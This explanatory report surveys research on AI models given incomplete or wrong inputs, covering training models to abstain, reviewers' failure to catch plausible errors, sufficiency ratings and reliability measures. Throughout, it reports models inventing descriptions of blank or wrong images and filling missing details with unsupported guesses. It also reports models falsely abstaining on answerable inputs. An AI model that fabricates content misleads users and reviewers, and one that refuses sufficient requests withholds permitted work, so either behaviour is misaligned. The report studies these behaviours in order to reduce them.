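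Mirages became much rarer in all 15 training runs. The released models produced them on 45% to 88% of the blank and wrong images, and the trained models on 2.9% to 18.1%. The table shows the average of four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages, black image | 74% | 0.4% |
| Mirages, wrong image from another domain | 24% | 3.5% |
| Mirages, wrong image from the same domain | 38% | 24% |
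| False abstention, right image | 2.6% | 15% |

The training almost eliminated the mirages that a model can avoid by recognising a black image or the wrong type of picture. It helped much less when the model had to examine the details of a similar picture.

False abstention ranged from 3.5% to 25% across the four runs, although they used the same model and training method and differed only in their random starting point. The runs with the fewest mirages abstained most often when given the right image. One run with another model, InternVL3-8B, reached 44% false abstention, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%.

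Much of this variation seems to come from differences in the threshold for declining. Without further training, Ahmed and colleagues made one Qwen run less likely to begin a reply with a refusal. On their development questions, its false abstention rate fell from 29% to 10%, while its mirage rate was still only about 10%. When they adjusted two of the runs to have the same false abstention rate, their mirage rates differed by less than 3 percentage points.

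Ahmed and colleagues also varied the examples in the second stage. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with the right images, its mirage rate rose from 45% to 96%. Adding unanswerable questions about the right images, with refusals as the target, lowered it to 77%. Adding blank and wrong images lowered it to 6%. The choice of examples therefore changed the mirage rate by up to 90 percentage points in a single 7-billion-parameter model. The trained model also abstained more often as the researchers blurred the right images, from 22% of the clear images to 75% of the most blurred, though they had not added blurred images to its training.

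### Ten updates on one problem

*AbstentionOPSD* (November 2026) needs far less data. The method uses two copies of the same model. One copy is instructed to answer if the question gives enough information and to abstain if it doesn't. The other copy gets no instruction and writes 32 responses to a problem. At each token, the training moves the second copy's probabilities towards those of the first. The researchers made ten updates this way with a single problem, which asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem doesn't give the initial rate. The training data include neither an answer nor a label that marks the problem as unanswerable.

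The researchers then tested three sizes of Qwen3 on 404 unanswerable and 340 answerable questions about mathematics, history and science. In the table, "with instruction" means the original model with the instruction in its prompt. The values of d′ and c include the usual correction for rates of zero.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained on unanswerable questions, original | 53.5% | 47.0% | 47.8% |
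| Abstained, with instruction | 69.6% | 74.8% | 78.7% |
| Abstained, after training | 64.1% | 86.1% | 85.9% |
| False abstention, original → trained | 0.3% → 0.3% | 0.0% → 3.2% | 0.0% → 2.6% |
| Right on answerable questions, original → trained | 85% → 84% | 91% → 87% | 92% → 89% |
| d′, original → trained | 2.71 → 2.98 | 2.90 → 2.91 | 2.92 → 2.98 |
| c, original → trained | 1.27 → 1.13 | 1.52 → 0.37 | 1.52 → 0.42 |

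In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the training greatly reduced the reluctance to abstain and left sensitivity (d′) almost unchanged. The original sensitivity is uncertain, because a model with no false abstentions in 340 questions could still falsely abstain nearly 1% of the time. At that rate, d′ for the original 4-billion-parameter model would be about 2.3. Even with this uncertainty, most of the change is in the reluctance to abstain.

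Tests inside the 4-billion-parameter model support the same conclusion. A linear probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well before and after training, with average AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.955. But training changed what the model did when its reasoning identified a problem with the question. It gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those cases before training and 4.5% afterwards.

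The gain depended on the training problem. Training on the payphone problem produced no gain when the researchers put the initial rate back in, so practice on a similar problem wasn't enough. Five short, non-mathematical problems with missing information raised abstention to 77% on average. There was hardly any improvement from two problems on which the copies with and without the instruction already behaved almost identically.

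The smallest model gained the least. Its overall accuracy peaked at 80.4% after four updates and fell to 73.1% after ten, so ten updates may have been too many for it. Its final abstention rate was lower than with the instruction alone.

### Whether size is still a limit

In the two families where researchers applied one method to several sizes, training changed behaviour more than size did. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B cut its mirage rate by 36 percentage points on average, about twice the 17-point difference between the released 7- and 72-billion-parameter models. Training also removed the larger models' advantage, leaving mirage rates of about 9% at 7 billion parameters and 10% at 32 and 72 billion. In Qwen3, the original 8-billion-parameter model abstained slightly less than the 1.7-billion one, while ten training updates raised its abstention rate by 38 points. These results don't give general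 shares for training and size, because both effects depend on the models and training methods the researchers chose.

The changes were easy to make, which is strong evidence that size was not what kept these models from abstaining on fairly obvious gaps. Qwen3 must already have been able to recognise many missing premises in history and graduate-level science, because ten updates on a payphone problem can't have taught it to. An instruction in the prompt was enough to bring out much of that ability.

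Size may still limit how well a model can tell insufficient inputs from sufficient ones. *AbstentionOPSD* works only if the model already responds to the instruction to abstain, and many of its test questions have their context deleted, which makes the gap easy to spot. With subtler gaps, lowering the threshold for abstaining would mostly make the model abstain when the input is sufficient. Sensitivity rose with size on Wu and colleagues' robot questions and Dong and colleagues' humidifier test, but those comparisons used released models whose training may also have differed.

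To separate the effects of training and size, researchers could train several sizes of one model family with the same method and test them on subtle gaps, such as being given the wrong X-ray, but of the right kind. They would need several training runs at each size, because two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model could differ by 21 points in false abstention. With only one run per size, a reader might attribute a difference like that to size.

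## When should a more capable system be trusted with incomplete inputs?

A larger model may ask about fewer gaps in its input than a smaller one and still make fewer mistakes, because more of its guesses are right. Which model deserves more trust depends on whether anyone catches the remaining mistakes, how much harm they do, and how much trouble a question causes.

### Errors that get past a reviewer

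In a hypothetical case, a company that supplies veterinary clinics uses a model to process order forms, and an employee reviews the results. On 100 of the forms, a detail such as the pack size is missing or unreadable.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as incomplete | 60 | 40 |
| Answered correctly | 10 | 42 |
| Answered wrongly | 30 | 18 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 15 (half) | 1.8 (a tenth) |
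| Errors left | 15 | 16.2 |

The larger model fills a gap with whatever clinics usually order, so its errors look like ordinary orders and the reviewer catches few of them. The smaller model's errors are often odd enough to stand out. After the review, about the same number of errors remain with either model.

The larger model leaves fewer errors when

18 × (share of its errors missed) < 30 × (share of the smaller model's errors missed)

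This is true unless the reviewer misses the larger model's errors more than 1.67 times as often as the smaller model's. In the example, the ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The larger model makes only 18 errors in total, and a reviewer who missed more than 60% of the smaller model's errors would leave more than that uncorrected. Plausible errors are therefore a reason to prefer the smaller model only if the reviewer is fairly good at catching its errors.

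Questions also have a cost. Let L be the cost of an error that gets past the reviewer, and c the cost of a question. Ignoring the time spent correcting the errors that the reviewer catches,

cost with the smaller model = 15L + 60c

cost with the larger model = 16.2L + 40c

The larger model takes less staff time when L is less than about 17c. The table starts with a question that takes 2 minutes of staff time and an error that takes 10 minutes, then changes one assumption at a time.

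| | Errors left, smaller | Errors left, larger | Minutes, smaller | Minutes, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 15 | 16.2 | 270 | 242 |
| Less typical orders | 16 | 32.4 | 280 | 404 |
| An error costs two working days (960 minutes) | 15 | 16.2 | 14,520 | 15,632 |
| A question costs 6 seconds | 15 | 16.2 | 156 | 166 |

The less typical orders might come from zoos, which often need something other than the usual pack. In that row, the share of the larger model's answers that are right drops from 70% to 40%, and the smaller model's drops from 25% to 20%. Both models flag as many forms as before. The larger model's drop is bigger because its guesses depended on the orders being typical.

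The smaller model does better when errors waste more time or questions take less, but only by 6 to 8%. When an error wastes two working days, 15 errors per 100 incomplete forms is too many anyway, and the company would do better to make the larger model ask more often. If the larger model flagged 60 forms, as the smaller one does, and was still right on 70% of the rest, it would make 12 errors, and the reviewer would miss about 11. The prompts and training described earlier can often lower a model's threshold for asking.

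### Do people catch plausible errors?

Even a reviewer who accepts everything makes few mistakes if the system is accurate enough. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* simulates this using data on how much people rely on AI. When the AI's accuracy rose from 50% to 90%, average reliance rose by about 8 percentage points, but the predicted error rate of inexperienced clinicians on complex tasks fell from 41% to 9%. This is a good argument for using the more capable system on ordinary work, but a weaker one for using it on incomplete inputs, because a system that is right 90% of the time overall may be right much less often when it has to fill in missing information.

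The mistakes are also concentrated among particular people. In the earlier example of animals on leads, the larger model made 20 mistakes on 1,000 blurred photographs, and all 20 were photographs of cats. A reviewer who expects animals on leads to be dogs would probably accept the model's answer of "dog".

The best-known evidence that people overlook such errors comes from a 2024 study of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues. Participants marked each model answer as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. At almost every other level of difficulty, in all five kinds of task, they accepted too many wrong answers for their checking to be a dependable safeguard. They could tell which questions were hard, but often accepted wrong answers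 to those too.

According to Futurism, a technology news site, the participants misjudged answers 10% to 40% of the time. If that range applied to wrong answers alone, people would catch 60% to 90% of errors, far more than the tenth in the invented case. Most participants weren't experts, though, and the models date from 2020 to 2023. The study also reports these mistakes by question difficulty, which doesn't show whether a larger model's errors are harder to spot.

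*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests that more directly by having 15 AI models judge one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones carried an early mistake consistently through to the end. At these rates, about 10 of the smaller model's errors and 15 of the larger model's would remain undetected in the invented case.

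That doesn't make the weaker model the better choice overall. On one set of fairly easy math problems, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than the 27B version, and it was still 2.5 points behind after GPT-4o had filtered out the solutions it judged wrong. None of these problems lacked information, though, and people may notice different errors from those that models notice.

Experts can also do badly when a system they trust is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

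| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If reviewers caught the larger model's 18 errors at these rates, 10 to 14 would remain, fewer than the 15 left by the smaller model. But an experimenter chose the incorrect suggestions that reviewers saw, so those may be easier or harder to spot than a capable model's own mistakes.

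Training in using AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three cases. This group's diagnostic score was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after statistical adjustment. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service. The effect on the three altered cases was probably larger than 14 points, because the average includes three cases with sound advice. The comparison group had error-free advice, so the trial doesn't show whether physicians would do better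 without AI.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how much people could add to a stronger system. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, compared with 49.9% for the majority answer of several people. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which is about 29% of the model's errors. A reviewer would fix fewer errors than that, because they would have to know which answers to override. When the researchers passed questions to people based on confidence, accuracy rose by 0.4 points, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably.

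They also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for questions on which it had low confidence. People's accuracy improved by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The participants were not experts, but the results roughly fit the case for caution, which predicts that assistance improves people's accuracy mainly by giving them right answers to adopt and doesn't make them much better at rejecting wrong ones.

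A reviewer may also become less alert because a capable model rarely makes mistakes. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people missed more targets when targets were rarer. In one test where 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and combining several people's judgments raised the miss rate. People are also slow to notice when a system's errors become more common. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, only 12.5% of 48 participants reported noticing that an AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when asked directly. If the supply company started receiving orders from zoos, its reviewer might not notice that the larger model's guesses had got worse.

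The evidence from human reviewers supports the claim that reviewers miss many plausible errors, but not the specific contrast between a half and a tenth. The evidence that weaker and stronger models differ comes mainly from AI reviewers.

### A sufficiency rating alongside confidence

A system can rely less on reviewers if something other than the answering model's confidence helps decide when to abstain. Joren and colleagues used a second model to rate whether the documents supplied with a question were sufficient to answer it. They did not make the system abstain whenever the rating was "insufficient", because models answer many such questions correctly. Instead, they combined the rating with the answering model's confidence:

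score = β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × sufficiency

Sufficiency is 1 if the rater judges the context sufficient and 0 if not. The score's weights come from a logistic regression trained to predict wrong answers, and the system abstains if the score is below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system answer fewer questions but get a larger share of them right, so a hospital and a fiction writer could use the same system with different thresholds.

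The extra term can help in the earlier example, where the larger model was 98% confident of "dog" with no image but only 80% confident of "cat" with a clear photograph of one. Suppose the score is confidence + 0.3 × sufficiency. The answer without an image scores 0.98 and the answer with the photograph scores 1.10, so a threshold of 1 separates them.

Joren and colleagues estimated the models' confidence in two ways. For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether its answer was right. For commercial models, they asked for the two most likely answers and a probability for each, because so many queries would be expensive. To rate whether the context was sufficient, they used FLAMe, a model with 24 billion parameters. FLAMe could read only short texts, so they split the documents into pieces and counted the context as sufficient if any piece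 was. This could miss cases where the answer depends on facts in two different pieces.

Combining a model's confidence with a rating of whether the input was sufficient raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, compared with using confidence alone. The gain was over 10% for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA when the system answered only the highest-scoring questions, and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of them. For Gemma on another question set, Musique, the rating added nothing. Joren and colleagues suggest that Gemma got so few of those questions right (18.4%) that its confidence already predicted most of its errors.

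The method rewards right answers whether or not the context supports them. If nearly all the questions used to fit the weights are about typical cases, guesses will usually be right and the sufficiency rating will get little weight. A company that expects unusual cases should therefore include them in the fitting data, or require a "sufficient" rating for high-stakes actions, however confident the model is.

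That stricter rule can save time despite its extra questions if each error takes long enough to fix. Suppose the supply company also receives 900 complete forms, and its rater judges 93% of each kind of form correctly. The system would ask questions about 93 incomplete forms and 63 complete ones. If the larger model answered the other 7 incomplete forms and got 30% of them wrong, about 2 errors would get past the reviewer. At 10 minutes per error, the process would take 331 minutes in total, compared with 242 for the larger model alone, assuming that it asks nothing about complete forms. At two working days per error, the rule would reduce the total from 15,632 minutes to about 2,100.

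### Checks before and during use

Some gaps don't need a model to find them. Ordinary software can check whether an attachment arrived, whether an image is entirely black and whether a required field is empty. Detecting a wrong image is harder. One of the methods that Ahmed and colleagues tested was a gate that scores how well an image matches the question and stops the input if the score is too low. If the system answers only inputs that pass the gate, then

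mirage rate ≤ P(blank) × e₁ + P(unrelated) × e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are the shares of blank and unrelated images that get through. Suppose 1% of inputs are blank and 2% have an unrelated image, and the gate stops all of the blank images and 70% of the unrelated ones. Mirages can then occur on at most 0.6% of inputs. Ahmed and colleagues set their gate to let through 95% of valid inputs, so in this example it would also stop nearly 5% of all inputs by mistake, about eight times as many. A gate of this kind is therefore more useful if a stopped input leads to a quick request for another photograph than if it ends the task.

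The models trained on blank and wrong images to decline kept more accuracy than any detector or prompt in the same comparison, at the same rate of false abstention. A gate is still useful for a commercial model that a customer cannot retrain. But a gate does not show whether the relevant detail is legible, which requires a measure of image quality. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of AI that helps doctors examine the oesophagus, recommends an indicator that might account for camera speed and inspection time, but did not test one.

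Before deployment, a company can test the system by removing evidence from its own records. For example, it could delete one necessary detail from each of a set of orders it has already filled, then run both versions. The complete versions measure false abstention, which is how often the system declines to act when it has enough information. The sample should include orders where the usual guess would be wrong, because a capable model may pass a test of typical orders without noticing that a detail is missing. If the company has also trained the model, the test must not reuse the training material. Ahmed and colleagues grouped questions that shared an image or wording, and put each group entirely into either training or testing.

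The company can continue the test while the system is in use by mixing a few altered forms into the daily work. This measures how many errors the reviewer catches, the number the invented case depends on most. It also makes errors less rare, which may help the reviewer stay alert. Someone has to remove the altered forms before the warehouse acts on them.

Another check is to require the model to label each detail as read from the input, inferred or missing. A label such as "Pack size: 12, inferred from the clinic's last three orders" helps the reviewer see which details to verify. If labels raised the share of the larger model's errors that the reviewer catches from a tenth to a half, 9 errors would be left instead of 16. But a model that describes an image it never received could also label an invented detail as "read". Requiring the model to quote the words it relied on, and using software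 to search for them in the form, can catch some of these false labels.

What reviewers see beside the label also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared ways of helping people check facts. Showing them only the evidence the AI had found, without its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on items where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no measurable harm. A long list of sources may not work as well, because the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on surface features such as length, formality and the number of citations. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer may also reduce overreliance, but *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, calls the evidence for this preliminary.

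### Reliability measured separately from accuracy

Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of attempts. One always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 40, so its user can learn which tasks to give it. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish such agents by running each task several times and calculating

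outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The predictable agent scores 1 and the other scores 0.04.

Researchers tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They measured consistency, robustness to rewording and technical faults, how well confidence predicted success, and how often and how badly agents broke rules. Over those two years, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability. Larger models generally had better calibration, robustness and safety, but smaller ones were often equally or more consistent. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, so their runs vary more. On the general assistant tasks, confidence did not become noticeably better at separating successes from failures, and it got worse in some of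 the newest models. Developers who use a model's confidence to decide when it should ask for more information should therefore retest that confidence after every change of model.

A single run may not show how reliable a model is. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of 12 language models used to mark medical assessments, ran each model three times and found that several with excellent results on one run failed completely on another.

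These measures don't replace tests in which information is missing. An agent that fills every gap with the same unsupported guess is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to faults by dividing accuracy with faults by accuracy without them, so an agent that reports a broken tool loses as much accuracy as one that makes up a result. They also reword instructions, but the rewordings keep the original meaning, so they never remove a detail the agent needs.

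Averages are least useful when a few errors cause most of the harm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic, and recommends examining everything an agent does during a task, not only the final result. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score for the same reason, and treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint. They also argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when someone approves its work, but unacceptable when its output takes effect immediately. When inputs are incomplete, approval is a safeguard only to the extent that the reviewer can tell which details the agent filled in.
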